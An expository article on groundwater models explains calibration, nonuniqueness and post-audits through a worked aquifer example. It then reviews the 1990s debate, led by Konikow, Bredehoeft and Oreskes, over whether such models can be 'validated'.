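# Post-audits of groundwater model predictions and the dispute over whether groundwater models can be validated

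## How a groundwater model makes a prediction and how the prediction is checked

Groundwater fills the pores and cracks of rock and sediment below the land surface. An aquifer is a layer of rock or sediment permeable enough to supply wells. A groundwater model calculates, nearly always by computer, how the water in an aquifer moves and how its level responds when people pump it, divert it or bury waste near it. Such models commonly forecast a decade or more ahead, according to the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) in *Refinement of Ground-Water System Understanding Through Time*. Planners of radioactive waste repositories need estimates for thousands of years.

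Some years after a forecast, hydrogeologists can compare it with measurements from wells, which is called a post-audit. Several early post-audits found large errors. In 1992 Leonard Konikow and John Bredehoeft argued from such cases, and from logic, that nobody can validate a groundwater model. Ghislain de Marsily and others replied that modellers can and must validate their models. The two sides disagreed partly about the word "validate", but also about what had caused the errors and whether a test over a few years can support a prediction over a much longer period. One small aquifer, simple enough to work out by hand, is enough to introduce the hydrogeology involved.

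### Head, flow and the water budget

Hydraulic head is the level to which water rises in a well, expressed as a height above a fixed reference. Groundwater flows from high head to low head. Under Darcy's law, the flow through each square metre of aquifer equals the slope of the head multiplied by the hydraulic conductivity, which is high for gravel and very low for clay. An aquifer's transmissivity, T, is its conductivity multiplied by its thickness, and it measures how readily the whole layer passes water. A layer 50 m thick with a conductivity of 10 m/day has a transmissivity of 500 m²/day.

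The model also relies on mass balance, which means that water entering a piece of aquifer must either leave it or stay there and raise the head. Most of the inflow is usually recharge, the part of rain and snowmelt that soaks down past the roots of plants. Rivers, springs and wells take water out. The modeller also has to specify what happens at the model's boundaries. A river may hold the head constant along one boundary, while solid rock may prevent flow across another.

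Consider, then, an aquifer that runs 5,000 m from a no-flow boundary to a river. Every quantity below is for a strip one metre wide. Recharge arrives evenly at a rate R, x is the distance from the no-flow boundary, and L is the full 5,000 m. Once the heads have settled into a steady state, all the recharge that lands between the boundary and point x has to pass x on its way to the river, so the flow there is Rx. Darcy's law sets the same flow equal to T times the slope of the head. The slope is therefore Rx/T, and adding up the slope from the river back to x gives the height of the head above the river:

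h(x) = R(L² − x²) / (2T)

At the no-flow boundary, where x is zero, this becomes RL²/(2T). With R = 0.0002 m/day, about 73 mm a year, and T = 500 m²/day, the head there stands 5 m above the river. Halfway along it stands 3.75 m above. The river receives everything that falls on the strip, which is RL, or 1 m³/day for each metre of bank. (The formula treats T as constant. That is fair for a thick layer whose water level changes by only a few metres.)

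### From a picture of the site to a working code

The modeler has already decided that the strip's aquifer is one layer, that recharge is even, that the river controls one end and that nothing crosses the other. Hydrogeologists call this set of decisions the conceptual model, which ASTM (1993), the American standards body, defines as an interpretation or working description of the physical system. The next step is to turn that description into equations, as Darcy's law and the mass balance did above, and the last is to solve them. *Regulatory Perspectives on Model Validation in High-Level Radioactive Waste Management Programs* (1999), a white paper by staff of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its Swedish counterpart, SKI, describes the same sequence.

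No simple formula works for a real site, because the layers vary, the boundaries bend and the wells switch on and off. A computer code therefore divides the aquifer into many small cells, writes a water balance for each one and solves all the balances together. To look for mistakes in the code, programmers routinely give it a problem with a known answer, such as the strip above, and check whether it returns 5 m. Most authors call this verification. The National Academies' *Issues in the Development and Use of Models* pointed out in 1990 that exact answers exist only for simple cases, so programmers often have to assume that a code that is accurate on those will also be accurate on complicated ones. To rely less on this assumption, they also run invented, more irregular problems on independent codes and compare the results.

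Passing shows only that a code solves its equations correctly, which it would do even with the wrong transmissivity for the aquifer. Whether the equations, parameter values and boundaries describe a particular site is a separate, harder question. The white paper from the NRC and SKI leaves the mathematics and numerical solution to fairly standard methods and concentrates on confidence in the conceptual model.

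The vocabulary is not settled. South Africa's water department, in *Model Verification*, uses "verification" to mean a further round of matching a calibrated model to historical field data, which has little to do with debugging code. The meaning of "validation" is even less settled. The National Academies committee found no consensus among groundwater hydrologists on how to define or achieve either verification or validation.

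### Calibration and its blind spot

Hydrogeologists measure R and T, but a model built directly from measured properties often matches the observed heads and flows poorly. Tiedeman and Hill (2007), in *Model calibration and issues related to validation, sensitivity analysis, post-audit, uncertainty evaluation*, attribute this to inaccurate measurements and to the difference in scale between the measurements and the model. A test on a core sample covers a few centimetres of rock, while a model cell may cover a field. Hydraulic conductivity also varies by three or four orders of magnitude across a typical contaminated site, according to the National Academies committee. The committee noted that drilling, still the main way to measure this variation, is expensive and disturbs the ground being studied.

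Modellers adjust the parameters in the model's equations, such as transmissivity, until the calculated heads are reasonably close to the heads measured in the wells. This is called calibration, or history matching. Some modellers do it by trial and error, and others use software that searches for the best fit.

Suppose three wells in the strip show heads of 5 m, 3.75 m and 1.8 m above the river, at distances of 0, 2,500 and 4,000 m from the no-flow boundary. With R = 0.0002 m/day and T = 500 m²/day, the model reproduces all three heads exactly. Doubling both R and T leaves the heads unchanged at the three wells and everywhere between them, because the formula divides R by T. This section calls the original pair the low-flow model and the doubled pair the high-flow model.

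| | Low-flow model | High-flow model |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge, R | 0.0002 m/day | 0.0004 m/day |
| Transmissivity, T | 500 m²/day | 1,000 m²/day |
| Head above river at the no-flow boundary | 5 m | 5 m |
| Head above river halfway along | 3.75 m | 3.75 m |
| Flow to the river before any pumping, per metre of bank | 1 m³/day | 2 m³/day |
| Fall in head at the boundary when a well there extracts 0.2 m³/day per metre of width | 2 m | 1 m |

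More observation wells or better instruments would not distinguish the two models, since both give the same head at every point. The heads determine only the ratio of R to T, and infinitely many pairs of values share that ratio. Hydrogeologists use the term nonuniqueness when different models fit the same measurements equally well.

It is tempting to think that a longer record would settle the matter. Over time, the head also depends on storage, the volume of water that each square metre of aquifer releases when the head falls by a metre. With S for the storage coefficient, the equation for the strip is

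S ∂h/∂t = T ∂²h/∂x² + R

and doubling S, T and R together again leaves every head unchanged, in wet years and dry ones. If recharge drops by a tenth and stays there, the head at the boundary eventually falls by 0.5 m in both models. A modeller could calibrate on one decade, test the result on the next, and see both models pass.

The difficulty in this artificially simple strip also arises in practice. Hill and Osterby (2003), in *Determining extreme parameter correlation in ground water models*, found that modellers who have heads but no significant observed or imposed flows generally cannot estimate conductivity and recharge separately. Knowling and Werner (2016), in *Estimability of recharge through groundwater model calibration*, attribute the nonuniqueness to the correlation between these two parameters and to observations that contain too little information. Modellers still encounter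 the problem. In *Request for Assistance with PEST++ Identifiability and Parameter Bound Issues*, Kumar (2026) asked an online group for help with a calibration, and Richard Winston replied that heads alone could at best yield the ratio of recharge to conductivity.

A flow measurement can distinguish between the two models. If gauging shows that the river gains 1 m³/day from each metre of bank, modellers can reject the high-flow model. Modellers have traditionally calibrated on both heads and river discharge, but Schilling, Cook and Brunner (2019), in *Beyond Classical Observations in Hydrogeology*, argue that even the two together often carry too little information. They recommend adding water temperature, dissolved tracers and the age of the water, among other data. Modellers can also keep the parameters within believable limits by using pumping tests, soil samples and experience at similar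 sites, which the National Academies committee called prior information. A pumping test that put T near 500 m²/day would favour the low-flow model, provided that the ground near the test well resembled the rest of the 5,000 m.

None of this helps if the conceptual model is wrong. The committee warned that calibration then becomes a fitting exercise that forces the parameters to compensate for a missing process or a misplaced boundary. The fit may still look good, because groundwater models nearly always have enough adjustable parameters to match a limited set of observations. The committee also remarked that modellers practically never declare their own models invalid.

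### The prediction

So far the two models have agreed about everything that anyone measured in the wells. They part when someone proposes to pump. Let a row of wells along the no-flow boundary extract q cubic metres a day per metre of width. In the new steady state the flow toward the river is smaller by q at every point, so the slope of the head is smaller by q/T, and over the whole length L the head at the boundary comes down by

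drawdown = qL/T

Drawdown is the fall in head that pumping causes. For q = 0.2 m³/day, the low-flow model gives a drawdown of 2 m and the high-flow model gives 1 m. The drawdown formula doesn't include recharge, so an error in recharge can no longer cancel the error in T and hide it.

In the committee's view, a good fit to the past does not guarantee good predictions, especially when past conditions did not test the part of the model that the prediction depends on, as is the case here. Both models are adequate for estimating how a drought would change the heads, but one is wrong by a factor of two about the effect of the wells. Reilly and Harbaugh (2004), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Ground-Water Flow Models*, therefore insist that a reviewer can judge a model's adequacy only if the reviewer knows the study's objectives.

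A wrong boundary can cause as large an error as a wrong parameter, and it may also go unnoticed until pumping starts. No water crosses the far end of the strip, either because there is impermeable rock there or because the end is a flow divide, a line from which groundwater flows away in both directions. Modellers often place a no-flow boundary on such a divide because it is convenient and, in undisturbed conditions, accurate. But wells on a divide draw water from both sides. If the far side mirrors the near one, each side supplies half of the extraction and the drawdown is qL/(2T). With T = 500 m²/day, that is 1 m, the same as in the high-flow model with rock at its end. A conceptual error and a parameter error would then produce the same reading in the well, and telling them apart would require measuring a flow or drilling beyond the supposed boundary. More generally, according to the USGS,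 processes and boundary conditions that hardly matter under light pumping may become important under heavier pumping, and the period available for calibration is often too short to capture them.

Aquifers respond slowly, which complicates the prediction further. If the storage coefficient in the low-flow model is 0.1, the equation above gives about 70 per cent of the final drawdown after five and a half years and 95 per cent after about fifteen. Someone who checked the wells after a year or two would have seen only a fraction of the effect. The slow response also weakens a common test, in which the modeller calibrates the model on one part of the record and checks it against the rest. The National Academies committee objected that the two parts are not independent, because heads in the later part are still affected by conditions in the earlier part.

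### The post-audit and the two parts of its error

A post-audit compares a model's recorded prediction with later measurements. The USGS describes the usual practice as a study of accuracy several years after the date for which the forecast was made. Kidmose, Troldborg and Refsgaard (2023), in *Post Audit of Groundwater Model Predictions under Changing Conditions*, treat it as the last part of the modelling protocol. They recommend testing the original model on the new data and estimating the uncertainty of its predictions before revising the model and repeating the exercise. Once the modeller has recalibrated the model on the new measurements, a good match to them no longer tests its predictions.

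Explaining why a prediction missed is harder than finding that it did. A forecast of drawdown depends on a model of the aquifer and on guesses about how much farmers and cities will pump and how much rain will fall. Bad guesses can make even a perfect model's forecast wrong. To separate errors in the guesses from errors in the model, the auditor reruns the original model, unchanged, with the pumping and recharge that actually occurred. The difference between the original prediction and the rerun is the input error, and the difference between the rerun and the measurements is the model error.

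Suppose the modeller of the strip chose the low-flow model, expected an extraction of 0.2 m³/day per metre of width, and so predicted 2 m of drawdown. The wells actually extracted only 0.15 m³/day per metre, and the high-flow model was the correct one, so the drawdown in the well at the boundary was 0.15 × 5,000 / 1,000, or 0.75 m. The prediction was 1.25 m too large. Rerunning the low-flow model with the actual extraction gives 1.5 m, so the wrong pumping estimate accounts for 0.5 m of the error and the wrong model for the remaining 0.75 m.

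The split depends somewhat on the order in which the auditor corrects the model and the pumping, especially when both parts of the error are large. An auditor who had the true model could correct the model first. The high-flow model gives 1 m for the expected extraction and 0.75 m for the actual extraction, so this order assigns 1 m of the error to the model and only 0.25 m to the pumping. The total is the same. Auditors correct the pumping first because they have the old model but not the true one.

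The two errors can also cancel out. Had the wells extracted 0.4 m³/day, the true aquifer would have shown exactly 2 m of drawdown, as predicted. Rerunning the model with that rate would have given 4 m, revealing a 2 m model error that an equal and opposite input error had hidden. Something similar happened in Nebraska's Blue River Basin. The USGS reports that the forecast and measured declines there were roughly similar in size, although the forecast had greatly underestimated irrigation. Comparing only the forecast with the outcome can therefore lead auditors to accept a bad model or reject a good one.

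The National Academies committee traced prediction errors to variation in the ground that samples fail to capture, faulty measurements, and differences in structure between the model and the real system. All of these can contribute to the remaining 0.75 m of error. The rerun shows that something about the model was wrong, but the auditor needs other evidence to tell whether it was a number, such as T, or the conceptual model.

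Real post-audits compare many wells at once, and the simplest summary of their errors is the mean error, the average of predicted minus observed drawdown across the wells. It measures bias, the model's tendency to miss in one direction. Wells in the strip at 0, 1,250, 2,500 and 3,750 m from the boundary would have predicted drawdowns of 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 m, and observed drawdowns of about 0.75, 0.56, 0.38 and 0.19 m. The mean error is 0.78 m, and the model predicts too much drawdown at every well. Konikow's *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model* (1986), a post-audit of a model of central Arizona, found a mean difference of 73 feet across 77 wells, with predicted declines consistently larger than observed ones.

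A mean error near zero does not prove that a model is accurate, because an overestimate of 5 m at one well and an underestimate of 5 m at another average to zero. Auditors therefore also report the scatter, usually as the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared difference between each error and the mean error. For the four wells it is 0.35 m. Some papers, including Kidmose and colleagues, instead give the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and scatter. Its square equals the square of the mean error plus the square of the standard deviation, and for the four wells it is 0.86 m.

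Bias in a model's predictions suggests a shared cause, such as a transmissivity that is wrong throughout or pumping that fell short of the forecast everywhere, and correcting it may remove much of the bias. Scatter more often indicates local detail that the model leaves out. It matters little to someone planning a whole basin's water supply but a great deal to the owner of one well.

### Why waste regulators wanted validated models

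Predictions for a high-level radioactive waste repository cannot be checked by waiting, as predictions for a well field can. Groundwater is one route by which buried waste could return to the surface, so the case for a site's safety relies on models of groundwater flow and of the substances it carries. Davis, Olague and Goodrich (1991), in *Approaches for the Validation of Models Used for Performance Assessment*, a report prepared for the NRC, put the area of regulatory concern at more than 100 square kilometres and the period at 10,000 to 100,000 years. They concluded that there was no direct means of assessing how such a system would behave. A licensing decision would have to rely on calculations that nobody alive could check against the outcome.

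The regulators therefore asked for evidence about the models themselves. The NRC's licensing rule for repositories requires an applicant to support predictive models with a suitable combination of field and laboratory tests, monitoring data and natural analogues. Natural analogues are places where a comparable process has already run in nature for a very long time. In 1986 a federal appeals court ruled that the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency had acted arbitrarily when it used a computer model to set sulphur dioxide limits for two power plants, because no one had checked the model's predictions against actual conditions at those plants. The case concerned air pollution, but Davis and colleagues read it as a legal precedent for validating a model at the site where an agency plans to use it.

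Swedish regulators had meanwhile approached the problem from the technical side. Starting in 1980, SKI organised a series of international projects, which the white paper from the NRC and SKI summarises. INTRACOIN (1981–86) compared codes for the movement of radioactive substances, and HYDROCOIN (1984–90) did the same for groundwater flow and began work on validation. INTRAVAL (1987–93) then directly addressed whether the models described real rock and water. By October 1989 the U.S. Department of Energy, which would have to apply for the American licence, had its own draft, *A Validation Methodology for Performance-Assessment Models* (1989). Agencies in both countries were thus committed to validation, although the National Academies committee observed in 1990 that people rarely defined the word precisely.

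## The case that groundwater models cannot be validated

In *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), two hydrogeologists at the USGS, argued that nobody could supply the validation that waste agencies were asking for. They described a groundwater model as a scientific hypothesis, which tests may show to be wrong but cannot prove right. They called models valuable tools and supported testing them, since studying prediction errors leads to better models, but they wanted hydrogeologists to stop using the words "validation" and "verification".

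The general argument comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. A year later, in the editorial *Ground-water models*, Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993) acknowledged that Popper's view is not the only one, but said that they and many other scientists shared it. On this view, a test can show that a model is wrong but cannot show that it is right. Suppose that the low-flow model of the strip aquifer predicts 2 m of drawdown and the wells extract exactly the expected amount. If the head falls by only 1 m, the model is wrong as it stands. If the head falls by 2 m, the model passes the test, but a different model might have passed too.

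Konikow and Bredehoeft attributed the errors in real models to deficient conceptual models, numerical mistakes, and inadequate parameter estimates. They argued that calibration does not produce a unique answer, citing three case histories: the Dakota Aquifer in South Dakota, the bedded salts of New Mexico, and a post-audit from California's upper Coachella Valley.

### The Dakota Aquifer

When settlers first drilled into the Dakota sandstone, its water was under enough pressure to flow from most wells without a pump. Hydrogeologists had argued about the source of the water since N. H. Darton mapped the aquifer around 1900. In *Regional Flow in the Dakota Aquifer*, Bredehoeft, Neuzil and Milly (1983) reviewed the rival explanations and built a series of models to choose among them.

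Darton thought that water entered the sandstone where it crops out in the Black Hills and travelled hundreds of miles east, with some leakage through the shale above. In 1928 Russell proposed that the sandstone consisted of separate lenses and that the weight of accumulating sediment had squeezed the water in them. Meinzer suggested in the same year that the aquifer compresses slightly and releases water as its head falls. Forty years later Swenson argued that most of the water in the east rose from a deeper aquifer, the Madison limestones.

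The simplest of the 1983 models had one sandstone aquifer, with impermeable rock below it and a single leaky layer of shale above. Bredehoeft and colleagues estimated the sandstone's conductivity, about 1.6 m/day, from some 500 old drilling records. They then adjusted the shale's conductivity until the calculated heads resembled those on the map Darton had published in 1909. A value of about 0.00013 m/day produced heads that hardly rose above the land surface, but a hundredth of that value gave agreement they called "surprisingly good".

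They also built a model with three aquifers, which split the sandstone into two layers in the west and added the Madison limestones underneath. It matched Darton's measurements well too. The same map of heads was therefore consistent with a sandstone that receives nothing from below and with one that exchanges water with the Madison. The difference would matter to anyone who wanted to know whether wells in the limestone would lower the head in the sandstone. The one-aquifer model excludes any such effect by assumption, however well it fits the map. (Most of Darton's measurements came from east of the Missouri River. To the west, every model gave higher heads than his map.)

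Records of well discharge were more informative. Recorded discharge rose from zero in 1881 to about 1.4 million m³/day in 1912, nearly six times the natural flow that the three-aquifer model gave for the whole system. Bredehoeft and colleagues first modelled steady leakage through the shale, with no storage in the shale. The calculated drawdowns were much too large, and increasing the sandstone's storage did not fix this. They obtained a match only when they let the shale release water from storage as the head fell. Later figures in The Groundwater Project's *Storage Depletion in a Thick Confining Layer* are consistent with this. Of the 19.7 km³ discharged by wells and other outlets by 1980, only about 2 per cent came from storage in the aquifer, and most of the rest came from the confining layers.

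The early map of heads was not enough to determine which conceptual model was right, but a different kind of measurement ruled one out. Both results fit the thesis that models can be refuted but not proven, and they also show that a test can be useful without proving a model right.

The 1983 study also contains a field example of the ambiguity between the strip aquifer's low-flow and high-flow models. In their most detailed model of the shale, Bredehoeft and colleagues could multiply the transmissivity of one chalk aquifer and the vertical conductivity of the shale above it by the same factor with little effect on the heads. A pumping test is a standard way to resolve such ambiguity, but here the result also depended on the conceptual model. At the town of Wall, hydrogeologists pumped a well for 44 hours and, assuming no leakage from the shale, calculated a conductivity of about 0.4 m/day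 for the sandstone. Bredehoeft and colleagues allowed for leakage and calculated less than half that from the same measurements.

Another problem was that laboratory and borehole tests gave conductivities for the shale 10 to 1,000 times lower than those in the calibrated models. Bredehoeft and colleagues inferred that the water moves mainly through fractures, which the small-scale tests had missed, though the discrepancy could also be taken as evidence against the leakage. As a separate check, they simulated the movement of sulphate through the system. The simulation explained the present distribution reasonably well, and they wrote that this increased confidence in their account of the flow. De Marsily defended validation exercises in almost the same terms in 1992.

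### Salt and dolomite in New Mexico

Konikow and Bredehoeft cited the bedded salts of New Mexico, like the Dakota, as a case in which calibration had not narrowed the choice to one model. The salts contain the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository for long-lived radioactive waste from weapons production. The same difficulty is well documented at the site for the Culebra Dolomite, a water-bearing layer above the salt, though that example does not concern the movement of brine within the salt.

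The National Research Council's *The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1996) examined the models behind the project's safety assessment. The assessors assumed that people might one day drill into the repository and that contaminated fluid would then leak up the borehole into the Culebra. They treated the flow there as horizontal, two-dimensional and steady. The reviewing committee wanted them to examine other possibilities in more detail, including leakage into shallower layers, flow between layers, changes in climate and zones of vertical fractures. In its view, no amount of data would yield a unique description of a deep regional aquifer.

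The assessors had calibrated the Culebra's transmissivity against measured heads. But the committee pointed out that variations in transmissivity affect heads less than they affect the speed of the water, which largely determines when a contaminant arrives. A model could therefore reproduce the heads and still be badly wrong about the arrival time. There was also reason to doubt the transmissivity measurements, because at three wells a large pumping test produced values 20 to 60 times higher than tests on the individual wells had.

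The National Research Council committee's findings are weaker evidence of nonuniqueness than the Dakota study. Bredehoeft and colleagues ran two conceptual models and found that both matched the map. The committee identified alternatives that the assessors had not examined thoroughly, but did not show that any fitted the data equally well.

### From open systems to degrees of confirmation

*Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994), written by a historian of science, a philosopher and an earth scientist, makes the fullest logical case for this position. It begins with the difference between closed and open systems. A mathematical proof can establish a statement because mathematics is a closed system, in which the premises and symbols settle everything relevant. Nature is an open system, in which unstated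 or unknown conditions can affect the outcome. "Open" in this sense does not refer to water crossing the aquifer's boundary.

They give the example of a promise, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but a visitor finds nobody home and concludes that the promise was false. But the speaker had meant it, and had to leave because of a death in the family. The statement was incomplete because it did not allow for such an event.

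A groundwater model is incomplete in several ways. Nobody knows the conductivity or storage of every part of the aquifer. The modeller replaces the paths of water through pores with an average flow, and has to convert measurements on small samples into values for much larger cells. Even the data depend on assumptions about instruments and rocks. More drilling cannot remove the problem entirely, because closely spaced holes would change the properties being measured. Oreskes and colleagues remarked that one would have to mine out the whole region to know those properties perfectly.

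Any test of a model also tests these extra assumptions, which philosophers call auxiliary hypotheses. If a prediction fails, the modeller knows that something is wrong but may not know whether to blame the central idea or one of the auxiliaries. For example, rerunning the strip aquifer model with the actual pumping left 0.75 m of error and no indication of its cause. The argument thus weakens refutation as well as proof. A failed prediction refutes the assumptions only as a group, and a determined modeller can often save a favoured one by changing another. The inference about fractures in the Dakota's shale was a repair of this kind, and it may well have been correct. Oreskes and colleagues accepted the difficulty but held that one can in principle prove a theory false but not prove it true.

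In their view, a successful prediction creates a worse dilemma. They returned to the speaker who promises to stay home and revise the paper if it rains. This time the visitor finds the speaker at home revising and concludes that it must be raining, but the speaker may have decided to work on a dry day. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent, which means inferring "p" from "if p, then q" and "q". Likewise, a match between predicted and observed heads does not establish that the model is correct, even though a correct model would produce one.

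In the strip aquifer, a model can predict heads exactly and still be wrong. Compare the low-flow model, which has rock at its far end, with one that has half the recharge, half the transmissivity, half the storage and a flow divide in place of the rock. Before pumping, the two give identical heads because the ratio of recharge to transmissivity is the same. When the wells start to extract 0.2 m³/day per metre, half of the water in the second model comes from beyond the divide. Half the flow through half the transmissivity produces the same slope, and so the same 2 m of drawdown at the boundary. The heads agree at every well on the near side and at every moment as the drawdown develops. A modeller could calibrate the wrong model, predict the effect of the pumping, and find fifteen years later that the prediction was exactly right. Only other evidence, such as the flow to the river or a well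 beyond the divide, would reveal the mistake.

A faulty model can also appear correct because two wrong auxiliary assumptions offset each other. Oreskes and colleagues treated this as a special case of nonuniqueness and argued that the modeller often has no way of discovering it. Rerunning the model with the actual pumping in a post-audit can expose a model error that an input error has hidden, but not two errors inside the model that cancel under all the conditions in the record.

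Some textbooks used the word verification for checking a calibrated model against the part of the record held back from calibration. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the match is almost always poor enough that modellers adjust the parameters again, so the intended test becomes more calibration. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had argued that science should aim for empirical adequacy, or agreement with what people can observe, and need not aim for truth. Oreskes and colleagues said that calibrated models have only "forced empirical adequacy", because the agreement comes from repeated adjustment and new data require further adjustment.

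They cited a 1982 textbook, not a count of studies, for the claim that the adjustment is almost always necessary. The criticism also does not apply to a modeller who runs this comparison once, reports the result and leaves the parameters alone. That modeller has carried out a real test, even though success would not prove the model true.

Like the National Academies committee, Oreskes and colleagues warned against relying on a good fit to the past, for two reasons. Small errors in the inputs may have no visible effect over the years of record but a large one over a much longer period. The natural system may also change, so that future conditions no longer resemble those in which the model did well.

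A model can still be confirmed to a degree. Each successful test makes it more probable that the model's conception of the site is sound, and many tests of different kinds do so more than a few similar ones. In a report for the American regulator, Davis and colleagues had warned that tests outside the conditions relevant to a licence waste money and may lead people to reject adequate models. Oreskes and colleagues disagreed, because a success under unfamiliar conditions supports the model's underlying conception and a failure shows the limits of its use.

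Probability theory can make the idea of degrees more exact. An observation changes the odds between two models by the ratio of its probabilities under each. Suppose a modeller considers the low-flow and high-flow models equally likely. Both predict the three measured heads perfectly, so the ratio is one and the odds do not change. If a gauging of the river then gives a result ten times more probable under the low-flow model, the odds become ten to one in that model's favour, or a probability of about 91 per cent. How much a match supports a model therefore depends on how likely rival models were to match as well.

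### The official definitions

Oreskes and colleagues directed this argument at definitions that public bodies had adopted. In its 1986 environmental assessment of the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, the U.S. Department of Energy defined validation as determining "that the code or model indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". The International Atomic Energy Agency, in its 1982 glossary, considered a model validated if it gave "a good representation of the actual processes occurring in a real system". Oreskes and colleagues wrote that establishing that a model does this is not even a theoretical possibility.

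The objection is strongest where the definitions refer to processes. Two models with different processes can match the same data, as the one-aquifer and three-aquifer models of the Dakota did, so a match cannot show that the processes are right. The objection is weaker where the definitions use the word "good", because a representation can be good without being perfect, and evidence can make it more or less likely that it is good. The objection holds there only if "establish" means "prove beyond any possible doubt".

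Konikow and Bredehoeft took validation to mean a procedure that "can guarantee that a model is a correct representation of the physical world". Andréassian (2023), in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*, complained that "correct" is as vague as "valid". The word "guarantee" matters more, because if validation has to guarantee something about nature, it is impossible by definition, and no case history is needed to show it. Neither of the official definitions mentions a guarantee.

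Oreskes and colleagues allowed a narrower use of "valid". A valid argument contains no obvious errors of logic, and by analogy one might call a generic computer code valid if it is consistent and has no detectable flaws. They would not apply the term to the code's results at a particular site, because those depend on the modeller's data and assumptions.

Oreskes and colleagues also anticipated the reply that one can validate a model for a stated purpose, as the hydrogeologist Chin-Fu Tsang had proposed doing for a specific process, site or range of use. They answered that the site's parameters and conceptual model would still be underdetermined, however narrow the purpose. Tsang had conceded that a required accuracy might prove unattainable and would then have to be replaced with a more plausible requirement that was still acceptable. Oreskes and colleagues asked who would decide what was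 acceptable. Davis and colleagues wanted models adequate for showing compliance with the regulations, which raised the similar question of whether the regulations themselves were adequate. These are fair questions for a licensing authority, but they do not show that a model cannot meet a requirement once someone with the authority to set it has done so.

### What the impossibility of proof adds for groundwater

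The position combines three logically independent claims: that nobody can prove a model true, that groundwater models have predicted poorly, and that the word "validated" misleads the public. Much of the confusion in the dispute comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for the others.

The claim that groundwater models cannot be proved true is the most secure part of the case but, by itself, the least informative. Oreskes and colleagues accepted that no scientific hypothesis can be proved true, and thought much the same of many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models. People rely on unproven hypotheses whenever they board an aeroplane. If the general limits of induction were the only problem, water managers would have no special reason to distrust groundwater models.

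There is a particular reason to doubt that groundwater models can be validated, which is that many rival models often fit the available evidence. In much of physics, it is hard to find even a second theory that fits all the data. Oreskes and colleagues pointed out that modellers usually know the hydraulic heads best and the properties that produce them least, so they have to infer causes from effects. Many different causes can produce the same heads, as the strip aquifer and the Dakota both show.

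The success of the physics in a site model also lends little support to the model. Engineers and scientists have tested Darcy's law in a huge number of cases, as de Marsily emphasized in his reply. But successful applications elsewhere do not reduce the uncertainty about where a fault lies beneath a particular valley, and the local evidence may consist of a few dozen wells and a few decades of measurements.

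The specific argument from nonuniqueness therefore matters more than the general argument from logic, but its strength varies from case to case, and evidence can weaken it. River gauging ruled out the high-flow model of the strip, and the history of discharge from the Dakota's wells ruled out a shale without storage. Few plausible alternative models may remain where several independent kinds of data agree and the proposed pumping resembles past pumping, but there may be many where a model is based on heads alone and the planned use is unlike anything in the record, as with a waste repository.

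### What a record of poor predictions would establish

A model that nobody can prove true may still predict well. Oreskes and colleagues noted that observations supported Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy well for centuries before astronomers abandoned it. A wrong conceptual model can give good forecasts as long as conditions stay within the range where its errors do not matter. The argument that groundwater models cannot be validated therefore does not show that they predict poorly, which can only be established by comparing their predictions with later observations.

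In 1994 Oreskes and colleagues relied on a review of five post-audits in which no model had accurately predicted the future. They attributed such failures mainly to wrong conceptual models and to changes the modellers had not foreseen, and noted that in several of the five the calibration data covered too short a period. Five unsuccessful forecasts are good grounds for caution about similar ones, but they are too few to estimate how often groundwater models fail in general. An inaccurate forecast may also still be good enough for the decision at hand.

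In *Evaluation (not validation) of quantitative models*, Oreskes (1998) later argued that nobody can demonstrate the predictive reliability of a model of a complex natural system before it is actually used. This goes beyond the five cases, since it would apply even to a model whose past predictions had all been accurate. It is right about any single model taken alone, because past success does not ensure future success. But a large set of post-audits could show how often predictions from models of a certain type, built from a certain amount of data, fall within a stated error. That would be evidence about the next model of the type before it is used, much as the safety record of a type of dam is evidence about a new one. It would not help with a prediction for 10,000 years, for which no comparable record exists.

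### Whether the word misleads

In their 1993 editorial, Bredehoeft and Konikow based their case mainly on how the public understands the word "validated". They wrote that it gives a model an "aura of correctness" that they doubted many modellers would claim for their own work, and that the public has its own idea of what the word implies, whatever caveats modellers attach. In their response to de Marsily, they added that using the word makes hydrogeologists look foolish to other scientists, though they agreed with him that post-audits were useful.

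The claim that "validated" suggests too much does not depend on Popper, since someone who believes that tests can make a model very probably right may still accept it. But the claim needs evidence about how people understand the word, and the critics offered mostly professional experience. Oreskes and colleagues cited Konikow and Bredehoeft's long dealings with scientists and officials, who tended to take a "validated" model as essentially true. None of the critics reported a survey of readers or a comparison of decisions made with and without the word.

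The Department of Energy's definition of validation lends this case some indirect support, since it shows that at least one agency seeking a licence equated validation with showing how the real world behaves. Oreskes and colleagues also objected that the language of validation presupposes success. For example, one group had described the first step of validation as developing a strategy for demonstrating compliance with the regulations. Oreskes and colleagues had never seen a paper report that the data invalidated its model, and the National Academies committee had made a similar observation in 1990. They preferred to call a model's performance excellent, good, fair or poor, because such words lead a reader to ask "compared with what?"

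Davis and colleagues had tried to keep the word "validation" without its usual meaning. They wrote that models can never be validated, so validation is a process of building confidence that does not provide validated models. Oreskes and colleagues found this almost incomprehensible. The idea is reasonable enough, but an ordinary reader who learns that a model has gone through validation is unlikely to conclude that it remains unvalidated.

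On 5 February 1993 the critics' own agency, the USGS, endorsed their terminology. Its *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993) urged everyone who used groundwater models to read the 1992 paper carefully and told them to adopt its terms in their reports. The recommended terms included model testing, model evaluation, sensitivity testing, history matching and benchmarking. Oreskes and colleagues also proposed "benchmarking" for comparing a code with a known solution. The acting chief of the office argued that the choice of terms does not alter how much confidence a model deserves, but may help to convey that confidence to readers and remind modellers of it. An agency could accept this argument without taking a view on whether hypotheses can be proved.

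Oreskes similarly conceded in 1998 that changing how people describe them would not remove the uncertainties in large models, but she wrote that "calling a model validated does not make it valid". She recommended the term "evaluation", which does not imply a favourable result. The National Research Council's *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) described "evaluation" as the contemporary term for comparing a model's performance with observations. "History matching" and "quality assurance" had earlier been used as replacements for "validation". The Council noted that some of the earlier labels suggested a single act of approval.

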